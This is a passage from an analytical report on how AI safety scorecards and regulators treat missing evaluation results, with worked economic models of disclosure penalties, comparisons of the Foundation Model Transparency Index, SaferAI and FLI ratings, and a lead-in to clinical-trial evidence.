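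For the ten-test example, with σ at 0.20, the worst case is an overall mean of about 0.70, compared with Manski's 0.56. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that scores follow a bell curve with a known spread, so a reader who doubts that assumption is left with 0.56. Hu and colleagues also point out that the original bound holds only if more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. Some widely used models of publication don't meet this condition, so they developed a more general bound.

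Better records can help more than a better formula. Huang and colleagues searched public registries of clinical trials for studies of tiotropium, a lung drug, and found 24 with results and 8 without. The registries gave the planned size of the missing studies, which let them estimate all the parameters of Copas's model. Size acts much like an instrumental variable, because the model assumes that it affects publication but not the true benefit of the drug.

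A preregistered list of AI safety tests could serve the same purpose if it included each test's cost. The evaluator could then check whether developers mostly omitted the expensive tests. Cost would be a usable instrument only if models performed equally well on expensive and cheap tests, which is doubtful for long tests of dangerous abilities.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Filling the gaps with whichever method best predicts scores that are already known can fail badly under MNAR, as Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) found in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*. They took complete answers from opinion surveys, deleted half of the answers to each question and filled the gaps with statistical methods and language models. Because they had kept the deleted answers, they could check both how well each method predicted them and whether an analysis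 of the completed data correctly estimated the relationship between people's opinions and their political ideology.

When the deletions depended only on observed facts, the methods that predicted best also tended to produce the most accurate analysis. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for a standard measure of correct answers and 0.90 for a measure of how closely the overall distribution of answers matched the truth. When the deletions depended on the answers themselves, the correlations fell to 0.01 and 0.08, so choosing a method by its predictions was little better than choosing at random.

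A method can predict missing answers well by always choosing the most likely one, but the completed data will then vary too little. When data are missing not at random (MNAR), the remaining answers are also a distorted sample, so any method that learns from them reproduces the distortion. Even a well-established form of multiple imputation produced 95% intervals that contained the truth only 88% of the time under MNAR, compared with about 95% when the gaps were random or depended on observed facts.

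Holtdirk and colleagues deliberately chose survey questions for which MNAR gaps would matter, so the size of the effect may be different for AI safety scores. But the same problem would arise if a developer withheld its worst results. A method trained on the published scores would learn only from the better results, so it could overestimate the missing ones and still pass every check against other published scores.

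### When developers respond to the method

All these methods assume that the way gaps are filled doesn't affect which results are missing. Patients don't decide whether to drop out of a trial based on how the statistician will handle their missing data, but an AI developer can read the evaluator's scoring rule before deciding what to publish.

Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study two senders who want opposite outcomes and readers who average whatever they are shown without correcting for selection. Publishing a result above the current average raises the average and publishing one below lowers it, so each sender decides what to publish by comparing its results with the average. Each therefore publishes evidence that the other would leave out. An AI developer usually has no such opponent with access to its internal results. If an evaluator judged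 only by the available-case score, the developer in the ten-test example would do best to publish only its highest score.

A shift reduces this incentive but also changes which results are missing. Suppose the evaluator announces that each missing result will count as 0.33 below the developer's published mean. The developer has published seven results averaging 0.80 and is considering an eighth. Publishing it would remove one penalty, worth 0.033 on the overall score, but a low result would pull down the published mean, so the developer gains only if the eighth result is above 0.53. If hidden results are evenly spread between 0 and 0.53, they average 0.27, which is 0.53 below the published mean, so the announced shift of 0.33 is too small.

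If the evaluator raises the shift to 0.50, the developer will publish anything above 0.40. The results that stay hidden are now worse, averaging 0.20, so the correct shift is 0.60. With the published mean held at 0.80, the announced and correct shifts agree only at about 0.67. An evaluator who estimated the shift from gaps under the old rule would get a different answer, even with perfect data. Some scoring rules are designed to account for this response. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020), for example, presents methods that remove the incentive to withhold.

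## How do today's AI scorecards treat a missing result?

Some AI scorecards count a missing result as zero, some leave it out of the average, and some let expert graders decide what it means. This choice alone can reverse the ranking of two companies.

### Scoring a blank as zero

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard for companies that build large general-purpose AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information, and zero otherwise. Most indicators cover topics such as training data, energy use and usage policies, and only a few cover safety results.

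A company can sometimes earn a point by saying it has nothing to report. In the 2024 edition, several companies said for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data, and the researchers counted this as new information. Since 2025, a developer that lacks a figure, such as the energy its cloud provider used, can earn the point by saying so and naming the company that has it. A developer whose contract forbids disclosure generally earns the point too, if it is clear about the contract.

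Other indicators require the developer to have done something. One requires it to have evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results by the time of release. On that wording, a developer would get zero whether it openly said it ran no such tests, ran them and said nothing, or published the results a month late.

A zero can also mean that the researchers missed something. Two researchers score each indicator independently, and the company can then respond to the scores. In 2025, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. This stage raised the average score by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. For six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues searched public sources and had an AI agent do the same. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company,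 and it missed information that they had found on 4 to 16.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, also gives zero for a blank, but it scores promises instead of results. It rates the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. A company gets 0% for a practice its policy doesn't mention, 10% for barely acknowledging it, and up to 100% for a full and detailed commitment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will". Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

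A company can explain an omission and still get little credit. Cohere says in its policy that it leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature. It scored no more than 10% on the criterion for justifying such exclusions.

SaferAI's raters also ignore anything a company describes only in system cards or research papers. For example, they don't count Anthropic's 2022 account of open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of problems, noting that the company may since have stopped doing it. They acknowledge that a company with strong but undocumented practices could score below one with weaker practices and a clearer policy. They could also score a company too high if it doesn't follow its policy. xAI, for example, had committed in its policy to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model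 card.

### Companies that are missing altogether

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety policies. Six of them, including Mistral, never did, and SaferAI left them out of its ratings. Cohere, which had published a weak policy, therefore came last with 8%. A reader who looked only at the ranking could easily think Cohere had done worse than Mistral.

The transparency index partly avoids this problem by scoring important companies whether or not they cooperate. Of the 23 companies contacted for the 2025 edition, seven submitted reports. The index scored six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from public information because of their significance. The remaining ten, among them Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

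### Letting graders decide

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does rate Mistral and gives it an F for safety frameworks. The summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collect the evidence, and seven experts grade each company in the areas that match their expertise. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the area grades to get an overall grade.

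Where the staff found nothing, the entry on the grading sheet is usually "Not Mentioned". They found nothing for any of the risk assessment entries for DeepSeek and Mistral, and both companies got an F in that area. The grading scale defines that F as no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm. Missing entries give a grader evidence that there is no credible assessment, but not that serious harm is uncontrolled.

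Graders also interpreted missing information differently. When they assessed governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much this disagreement affected the final grades. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

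Scorecards sometimes report a blank as a finding. One indicator covers human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether access to a model makes people better at dangerous tasks. For most companies, the sheet records only that their documents mention no such trial of the current model. The index's summary, however, states that no company conducted one, which may well be true but can't be established from the blanks.

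The institute also sends companies a survey, and whether a company answers is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Five of the nine answered in 2026. Z.ai said in its response that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release. For DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, which didn't answer, the institute reported only that there was no public mention of such testing. All four got an F for risk assessment. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D for information sharing, so any credit Z.ai received for answering wasn't enough to lift its grade above Alibaba's, although the two companies may have differed in other ways.

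### Averaging whatever is available

*SlopBench*, which ranks models on repetitive writing, averages only the available outputs. Muse Spark 1.1 got the best score for essays even though it had no outputs for five of the 27 essay tasks. When the researchers used only the tasks that every model had completed, seven models changed places in the middle of the overall ranking, but all stayed within their published margins of error.

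Averages of this kind can still mislead, as one table of benchmark scores given to the Future of Life Institute's graders shows. It covers six tests from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, on which lower scores are better. Alibaba's model averages 56.3 and Google's 57.7, so Alibaba's appears slightly safer. But Alibaba's model has no score on one test, which measures how easily attackers can manipulate an AI agent. Google's model scored 68.0 on that test, one of its worst results. On the five tests with scores for both models, Google's averages 55.6, which is better than Alibaba's 56.3.

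Alibaba would need to score below 64.5 on the missing test to keep its lead over Google across all six. Of the seven companies with a score on that test, only Anthropic and OpenAI did that well. The Center for AI Safety publishes the scores, so there is no sign that Alibaba hid anything, but the missing result still makes its average look better.

Another table in the same index covers five tests from Stanford's HELM Safety suite, on which higher scores are better. Google's score on a test of social bias is listed as 0.00, but its published average of 0.87 matches the mean of its other four scores. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70. The zero probably marks a missing or failed run. If so, it was right to leave it out of the average but a mistake to print it as a score.

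### Scores for disclosing and scores for being safe

A developer can disclose everything about a dangerous model or very little about a safe one. Suppose two developers have equally safe models and run the same ten tests, where a higher score means a safer model. Each model averages 0.80 on seven tests and 0.30 on the other three. The candid developer publishes all ten results, while the silent one publishes only the seven good ones.

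| Scoring rule | Candid developer | Silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| One point per published result | 10 | 7 |
| Average of published results | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Average with missing results as zero | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average of all results, published or not | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If the pass mark is 0.70 and only published results are averaged, the silent developer passes and the candid one fails. Scoring the missing results as zero puts the candid developer ahead, but it does so by understating the safety of the silent developer's model. A count of published results also favours the candid developer, and would do so even if its three bad results had all been zero. The count measures openness correctly but does not show which model is safer. A rating of written policies, like SaferAI's, would ignore the test results.

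Expert graders could rank the two either way, because they see both the candid developer's openness and its bad results. xAI was in roughly the candid developer's position in the summer index. It had reported that Grok 4.1 did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and manipulation. The graders noticed these results, and one complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, but the company still got a D- for risk assessment, above DeepSeek's and Mistral's F. For current harms, where graders looked at benchmark scores and real incidents, xAI got an F and DeepSeek a D-.

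Overall rankings differ for similar reasons. DeepSeek scored 32 on the 2025 transparency index and xAI scored 14, while the Future of Life Institute placed xAI slightly ahead of DeepSeek. SaferAI rated Meta's safety policy slightly above Google DeepMind's, at 21% to 20%, but the institute's graders preferred DeepMind's. SaferAI explains such differences by saying that it scores explicit commitments and that DeepMind's policy relies more on discretionary phrases. These scorecards measure different things, so a company's position on one is weak evidence about its position on another.

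A buyer who wants a safe model should therefore be careful with a score like IBM's 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, the highest in the index's history. The score shows that IBM discloses a great deal, including its risk evaluations, but not that those evaluations went well.

### Have developers responded to the scores?

The average score on the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Too much changed between editions to conclude from these scores that the index first pushed companies to disclose more and then lost its influence.

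*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies to submit reports, whereas the researchers had previously searched for the information themselves. A company could therefore gain points by disclosing more or by pointing out public information the researchers had missed. On average, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of the rise in scores. The eight developers that were scored in both editions gained 19 points on average, so the rise wasn't just due to a different mix of companies.

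This is the best evidence that the index changed what companies publish, since the new information came out as part of the scoring process. However, most of that information concerned human labour, computing power and usage policies. Bommasani and colleagues found very little progress on some other indicators, including evaluations of how well safeguards work. They also warn that it is hard to say why companies change their behaviour, because they seldom explain their reasons and usually face several pressures at once.

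The transparency index has no comparison group of similar companies that nobody scored. An audit of facial recognition systems came closer to having one. In 2017, researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had gaps about as large as the first three had in 2017. Five companies are too few to be conclusive, but general progress in the technology would not easily explain the difference.

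The researchers changed most of the test for the 2025 edition. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in vague terms, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The mix of companies changed too. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were scored for the first time and averaged 21.5. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for about half of the fall from 58. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official summary, reports that seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, while IBM and Writer gained. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and Amazon by two.

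The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM. In 2025 the researchers had to compile reports for Anthropic and Mistral, although both companies had prepared their own the year before. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, so some of the lost points may reflect less effort by companies on reporting.

The index itself also lacks scores for five of the 19 companies contacted in 2024 and ten of the 23 contacted in 2025. If those companies could have scored anywhere from 0 to 100, the average for all contacted companies was between 43 and 69 in 2024 and between 23 and 66 in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the average may not have fallen.

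Some individual changes are clearer than the averages. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and stricter scoring cannot explain the change. Disclosure about security has improved, with eight of the 13 companies now describing how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to secure their models had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures that companies made for the index.

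Wan and colleagues also noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 ranking. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the five companies have other things in common. For example, several AI developers face copyright lawsuits, which gives them a reason to say little about their training data. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, averaged 78, so much fuller disclosure is at least possible for a company whose customers value it.

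## When do penalties for silence make reporting more honest, and when do they make it worse?

A low rank on a public scorecard does little harm to a developer whose customers ignore the ranking. Regulators, courts and large buyers can penalize silence more heavily. Fining companies for hiding bad results normally makes them disclose more of those results, but economists have found that some penalties lead companies to disclose less and others lead them to stop testing.

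### A fixed fine for hiding a result

In Dye's model without fines, when nine in ten developers have a result and scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, developers publish any score above 0.240. Now suppose a regulator sometimes discovers a hidden result and fines the developer. Let f be the expected fine, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the size of the fine. It is measured in the same units as the score, so an expected fine of 0.1 hurts a developer as much as losing 0.1 from its score. Developers without a result are not fined.

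If readers value silence at v, a developer that hides its result can expect v − f. It publishes any score above that, so the cutoff is t = v − f. The fair value of silence depends on the cutoff in the same way as before:

v = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Substituting t + f for v and multiplying out gives

pt² + 2[(1 − p) + pf]t − (1 − p)(1 − 2f) = 0

This derivation adds a fine to the earlier formula and does not come from a published paper. When p is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the equation becomes 0.9t² + 0.38t − 0.08 = 0, and the cutoff is about 0.154.

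| Expected fine | Cutoff | Share of silent developers hiding a result | Fair value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 68% | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 0.154 | 58% | 0.254 |
| 0.2 | 0.093 | 46% | 0.293 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 31% | 0.351 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.500 |

At an expected fine of 0.5, developers publish every result they hold, and silence means only that the developer did not run the test. The required expected fine is the same however many developers hold results, because a developer with a score of 0 would gain 0.5 by being mistaken for an untested one. If the regulator discovers only one hidden result in ten, the actual fine has to be 5, which is five times the difference between the worst and best possible scores.

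Evaluators should score silence higher when enforcement is stronger. If the fine stopped all developers from hiding results and an evaluator still scored silence at 0.240, untested developers would receive less than half the score they deserve on average.

### When buyers receive the money

*Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) reaches the opposite result for a different kind of penalty. In its model, the seller of an asset may hold a private estimate of its value. If the seller hides a low estimate, the buyer pays too much. If an investigator finds this out after the sale, the seller owes the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment.

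Suppose buyers pay v when the seller is silent, and the hidden estimate would justify only x. Let m be the chance of discovery times the multiple of the overpayment that the seller must pay. Hiding the estimate raises the price by v − x and costs m(v − x) in expected damages, so the seller's net gain is

(1 − m)(v − x)

If m is below 1, the gain is positive whenever x is below v, just as it would be without damages. A seller close to the cutoff has overcharged, and would owe, almost nothing, so the threat of damages does not change its decision.

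However, damages raise the price buyers will pay a silent seller, because the buyer gets the asset plus a chance of compensation. The higher price leads more sellers to stay silent. In this model, sellers disclose less often when damages rise or when investigators get better at catching them.

The effect is limited because at least half of the sellers that hold an estimate always disclose it. Dye also finds that higher damages encourage sellers to invest more in the asset before the sale, because a better asset is less likely to produce bad news. A similar law for AI could lead to both safer models and fewer published results.

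Changing one feature of the penalty at a time shows which features produce the result. The figures for each penalty are based on evenly spread scores with p at 0.9, whereas Dye uses a bell-shaped distribution.

| Expected penalty for hiding | Who receives it | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.240 |
| Half the overpayment | Buyers | 0.299 |
| Half the overpayment | The state | 0.240 |
| A fixed 0.1 | Buyers | 0.207 |
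| A fixed 0.1 | The state | 0.154 |

The cutoff rises only when the penalty is proportional to the overpayment and goes to buyers. If the state keeps the proportional penalty, the cutoff doesn't change. A fixed fine lowers the cutoff, though by less if buyers receive it.

A low score from an evaluator doesn't compensate anyone, so it gives customers no reason to pay more for a silent developer's model. Dye's result matters more for liability law and for contracts in which a developer promises to compensate customers for weaknesses it concealed. Even there the effect may be small, because buyers who expect little compensation will not pay much extra for it. Dye notes that shareholders who sue over hidden information typically recover far less than they lost.

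### When silence becomes a good sign

The threat of lawsuits can also lead companies to disclose less good news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a company whose value can drop at any moment without investors seeing it. The manager can prove good news at a cost or reveal bad news for free. If the manager hides bad news, an outside source may reveal it, and the company then faces an expensive lawsuit.

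In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model, without lawsuits, the share price drifts down while the company says nothing. Eventually a manager with good news finds it worth paying to prove it. With a serious threat of lawsuits, managers with bad news start to disclose it once the price has fallen far enough. If the damage to the company is permanent, they start when the benefit of the inflated price no longer exceeds the expected cost of being sued. Investors know that troubled companies sometimes disclose bad news at this point, so they find further silence reassuring and the price stops falling. Managers with good news can then avoid paying to prove it.

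Managers with bad news cannot all disclose it as soon as the price reaches that level. If they did, silence would prove that a company was sound, its price would jump, and hiding bad news would be profitable again. They therefore disclose at random, just often enough to keep the price steady. All the bad news comes out only when the expected cost of lawsuits exceeds any possible gain from hiding it.

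This result depends on good news being expensive to prove. A developer that has already written a system card can add another good score at almost no cost. But if proof requires expensive outside testing, strictly punishing developers for hiding bad results could lead them to publish fewer good ones. Buyers might still judge the model correctly on average, but researchers who need the actual scores to compare models would be worse off.

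Marinovic and Varas also consider a whistle-blower who pays to investigate the company and earns a reward for proving concealment. Under the US False Claims Act, for example, a successful whistle-blower can receive 15% to 25% of the money recovered. In the model, such rewards cannot end concealment completely, because whistle-blowers would stop investigating if there were nothing to find. A regulator with a duty to audit developers would have a reason to investigate even if it expected to find no violations.

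Good results can go unreported even when publishing is free and the state keeps the fines. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, analyse a rule that requires companies to disclose a value only if it is below a threshold. A company that hides such a value is more likely to be caught the further the value is below the threshold, and its penalty is proportional to how much the market overvalued the company.

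Suppose developers must publish any safety score below 0.20, p is 0.9, and the penalty equals the overvaluation. Under the strongest detection that Franke and Simons allow, their formulas give this pattern:

- Developers with scores below 0.10 obey the rule and publish.
- Those between 0.10 and 0.20 break the rule and stay silent.
- Those between 0.20 and 0.32 stay silent legally.
- Those above 0.32 publish voluntarily.

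Without the rule, everyone above 0.240 would have published. The rule therefore reveals the worst results but hides some middling ones, because readers judge silent developers less harshly once the worst developers are no longer among them. That trade is probably good for safety, where the worst results matter most. In Franke and Simons's numerical example, stronger enforcement left fewer companies' true values public in the end, but market prices were more accurate on average.

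### Penalties that discourage testing

A developer can skip a test to avoid any penalty for hiding a bad result. Economists have studied this problem since at least 1985, when Matthews and Postlewaite examined sellers who could test their products for free.

With evenly spread scores, a fine for hiding results can remove a developer's whole incentive to test. With no fine, readers value silence at 0.240, so an untested developer gets 0.240. A developer that tests publishes its score if it is above 0.240 and otherwise stays silent, which gives it 0.529 on average. Testing is therefore worth 0.289 to the developer. An expected fine of 0.1 reduces this to 0.258. At an expected fine of 0.5, a developer that tests publishes whatever it finds and gets 0.5 on average, but readers now give an untested developer 0.5 too. Testing then gains the developer nothing, so even a small testing cost will deter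 it.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares mandatory and voluntary disclosure for companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Testing is more valuable to a company under voluntary disclosure, because it can keep a bad result quiet and because customers suspect a company that doesn't test of hiding something. A duty to disclose removes both of these incentives to test.

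Companies in this model still gain something from testing under a duty to disclose, because they can set a price that suits the risk. But they usually gain less than the information is worth to society, and only half as much if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Voluntary disclosure leads more companies to test, and some of the additional tests produce good news that customers would not otherwise have heard. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either regime can be better overall, but they found no simple condition for telling which one is.

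Suppose that under voluntary disclosure, 90 of 100 developers run a test and 68 of them publish the result. Mandatory disclosure would reduce the number of published results if fewer than 68 developers kept testing, even if every developer that tested published its result. Readers might still prefer the smaller set of results, because it would include the bad ones.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In this earlier model, voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to gather information, and a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that this result assumes sellers and buyers are equally well informed before the seller investigates. If the seller already knows more, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the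 best outcome. AI developers usually do know more, because they have seen how earlier versions of the model behaved. They also seem unlikely to test too much for dangerous abilities, since the results matter to many people who will never buy the model.

Strict liability is a different remedy. It makes a company pay for any harm its product causes, however careful the company was. According to Polinsky and Shavell, mandatory disclosure then makes no difference, because customers know they will be fully compensated. As with a warranty, this would fail for a catastrophe that cost more than the developer could pay.

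### When inspections replace a company's own tests

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models an agency that inspects products when the company has reported nothing. If the agency finds that a product is harmful, it also learns whether the company knew, and fines the company if it did. A strict enough policy makes companies report honestly. But it also makes the public more confident in products that pass inspection, and a company that can rely on an inspection to sell its product has less reason to run its own trial.

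In one of their examples, the public initially thinks a product has a 40% chance of being safe. The company can run a free trial that has a 60% chance of giving a clear answer. One customer will buy if the product has at least about a 44% chance of being safe, while a more cautious customer requires 64%. Social benefit is profits plus customers' gains, minus harm and the cost of inspections.

| Chance that inspectors catch a harmful product | Fine | What the company does | Social benefit |
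|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Tests and hides bad results | 480 |
| 9% | 5,000 | Tests and reports honestly | 439 |
| 34% | 990 | Tests and reports honestly | 505 |
| 63% | 300 | Does not test | 451 |

With the strictest inspections, both customers buy unless the inspectors find a problem. The company's own trial could then only reduce its sales, so the company doesn't run one, even though the trial is free. With inspections at 34%, the less cautious customer trusts the inspectors, but the more cautious one still wants proof from the company, so the company has a reason to run a trial.

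A single policy may also have to cover companies in very different markets. When Dahm and colleagues added a second company to their example, the best policy let that company hide its bad results. Raising the chance of detection from 34% to 36%, with a slightly larger fine, cut the total benefit from 1,227 to 933. The second company stopped testing, and its customer then bought the product unless inspectors found a problem. The change is abrupt because the example has only three customers, each with a fixed confidence threshold for buying. Dahm and colleagues chose the numbers to show what can happen, not to estimate how strongly enforcement discourages testing in real markets.

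The same thing could happen in AI if a government institute tested silent developers' models, and customers treated a pass as enough. This would matter less if the institute's tests were as good as the developer's own, and more if the developer could run tests that outsiders could not, such as tests on versions of the model without safeguards.

### Penalising every blank

An evaluator can avoid discouraging testing by penalising every missing result on a fixed list of tests, whether or not the developer has that result. A developer with a bad score still chooses between publishing it and taking the penalty, so the disclosure cutoff does not change. But a developer that has not run the test is now penalised too, and it can avoid the penalty only by running the test.

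| Expected penalty | Cutoff under either rule | Value of testing if only hidden results are penalised | Value of testing if every blank is penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| 0.1 | 0.154 | 0.258 | 0.358 |
| 0.3 | 0.051 | 0.150 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

(These figures keep p at 0.9. In practice, developers would test less under the first rule and more under the second, and p would change accordingly.)

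A penalty for blanks is also much easier to enforce. The evaluator only has to see that an entry is missing, while a regulator that punishes hiding must show that the developer had a result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can sometimes show this because it can compel testimony and demand documents, but that a private certifier cannot. Scorecard compilers also lack these powers.

Penalties for silence also penalize developers with good reasons for not testing. A small company may be unable to afford a test, or a test may no longer be informative. With a penalty of 0.5 in the table, a developer would be willing to spend up to 0.5 on running a test, even if nobody learned much from the result. An evaluator could reduce this problem by granting exemptions requested before anyone could know the result. But if exemptions are too easy to get, a developer that expects to do badly will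 ask for one.

Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate which tests companies run. Existing rules leave gaps. American bicycle manufacturers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, nor must they test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress responds to a flame of a given strength for 30 minutes, but not how toxic the smoke is. A list of AI tests would have similar gaps, particularly if nobody updated it as models gained new abilities.

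### Punishing the bad news itself

A developer decides whether to publish a bad result by comparing the consequences of publishing it with those of hiding it. Regulators can therefore cause more hiding if they punish bad results severely but rarely catch developers who hide them.

Evans, Gilpatric and Liu (2009), in *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring*, study how honestly companies report their pollution. Companies pay a tax on the emissions they report and a penalty on any further emissions that an audit reveals. Audits may find more or less than the true amount. A higher tax discourages pollution but makes reporting less honest. More frequent audits and higher penalties make reporting more honest.

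Suppose the tax is $1 a ton and the penalty is $5 a ton. If regulators audit one company in ten, the expected penalty is at most $0.50 a ton, and companies do best to report nothing. If regulators audit four in ten, the expected penalty rises to as much as $2 a ton, and a company whose audits are accurate on average does best to report all its emissions.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of the tax is the consequences of publishing a bad result, such as lost customers or a delayed release. Removing these consequences would be a mistake, because they give developers a reason to make models safer. How severe they should be depends partly on how much harm disclosure prevents by itself. In the extreme case where disclosure prevents all the harm, Evans and colleagues find that the best policy has no tax on reported emissions and needs very few audits. This supports leniency toward developers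 who promptly report an incident that others can guard against, but it gives weaker support for leniency about a dangerous ability that stays just as dangerous once everyone knows about it.

### Filling the blank without informing anyone

Penalties for silence also encourage developers to publish something that technically counts as a result but reveals little.

A developer that expects a penalty for hiding a precise score can choose a test that gives only a vague result. Franke and Simons describe a 2020 model by Friedman and colleagues in which companies design their reporting systems to give the same good report for every outcome above a certain level, so that nobody can punish them for nondisclosure. In a related 2021 model by Bertomeu and colleagues, greater transparency comes with less precise information. An AI developer could likewise set up a test that records only whether the model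 scored above 0.50. An evaluator can discourage this by counting a pass as a score of 0.50.

Penalizing blanks can lead developers to choose easy tests if the rules require a test for deception but don't specify which one. Suppose a blank counts as zero, and a developer's model would score 0.40 on a demanding test and 0.90 on an easy one. The developer will run the easy test, and the evaluator will have a less accurate idea of the model than if the developer had left a blank and the evaluator had entered 0.5. The evaluator can prevent this by naming the exact test, version and settings, and by keeping some of the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

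A developer can comply with a demand for every result by publishing far more than anyone can read. If one result in 200 is alarming and a reader has time to check 20 at random, the reader has a 90% chance of missing it. Requiring a short summary in a standard format, with the worst result in each category and a link to the full data, would be simpler than penalizing developers for publishing too much, because such a penalty would be hard to define.

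These tactics are most attractive when the evaluator gives full credit for any entry. If credit depends on how informative the result is, a developer gains little more from reporting a vague pass or an easy test than from leaving the entry blank.

### Better detection or larger fines?

A regulator with a limited budget can try to catch more concealment or increase the penalty for it. In Franke and Simons's model, better detection does more. A company obeys the rule if its value is below

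A × {1 − 1/[(1 + ρ)q]}

where A is the threshold below which disclosure is mandatory, q is the intensity of detection, and ρ is the penalty as a multiple of the overvaluation. With q at 0.6 and ρ at 1, companies in the bottom 17% of the range below the threshold obey. Raising the penalty by a fifth increases this to 24%, while raising detection by a fifth increases it to 31%. Better detection has a larger effect because a company that is caught loses its inflated valuation as well as paying the penalty. A larger penalty adds only to the second loss.

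In the model by Dahm and colleagues, better detection can make hiding a bad result more attractive. When inspectors catch more problems, products that pass inspection look safer, so a company gains more from hiding a problem if the inspectors miss it. If sales rise steeply with public confidence, this gain can outweigh the greater risk of getting caught, and the regulator then needs a larger fine to keep companies honest. The fine in this model is fixed, so it doesn't increase when silence becomes more valuable, whereas the penalty in Franke and Simons's model grows with the overvaluation.

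A proportional penalty is not always better, though. If every hidden result is equally likely to come out, the penalty doesn't change the cutoff until it cancels the whole gain from hiding. Smaller proportional penalties work in Franke and Simons's model because the worst results are the most likely to come out. Hidden AI results may follow the same pattern, since outside testers and users are more likely to notice a serious weakness than a slight one.

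The main predictions depend on these conditions:

| Condition | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| The state collects a fixed fine for hiding results | Developers publish more bad results but have less reason to test |
| Buyers receive damages that are proportional to their overpayment but do not cancel the seller's gain | Sellers disclose less often but invest more in quality |
| Companies risk lawsuits for hiding bad news, and good news is costly to prove | Some bad news comes out, and companies stop proving good news |
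| Companies must disclose only results below a threshold | The worst results come out, and some middling ones disappear |
| Customers trust a product that passes inspection | The company may stop running its own tests |
| The evaluator penalises every blank on a fixed list | Developers test and publish more, but may choose easy tests, and those with good reasons for a blank also pay |
| Bad published results have severe consequences, and detection is weak | Developers hide more |
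| Regulators improve detection but keep a fixed fine | Hiding usually falls, but can rise if passing an inspection greatly increases public trust |

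## What happened when clinical trial sponsors were required to report results?

Medicine has a long record of using such penalties. Unlike AI safety, it also has a large set of unpublished results that outsiders have been able to read. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. Researchers can compare the FDA's files with the medical journals to find out what the missing results were.

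### What the missing antidepressant trials had found

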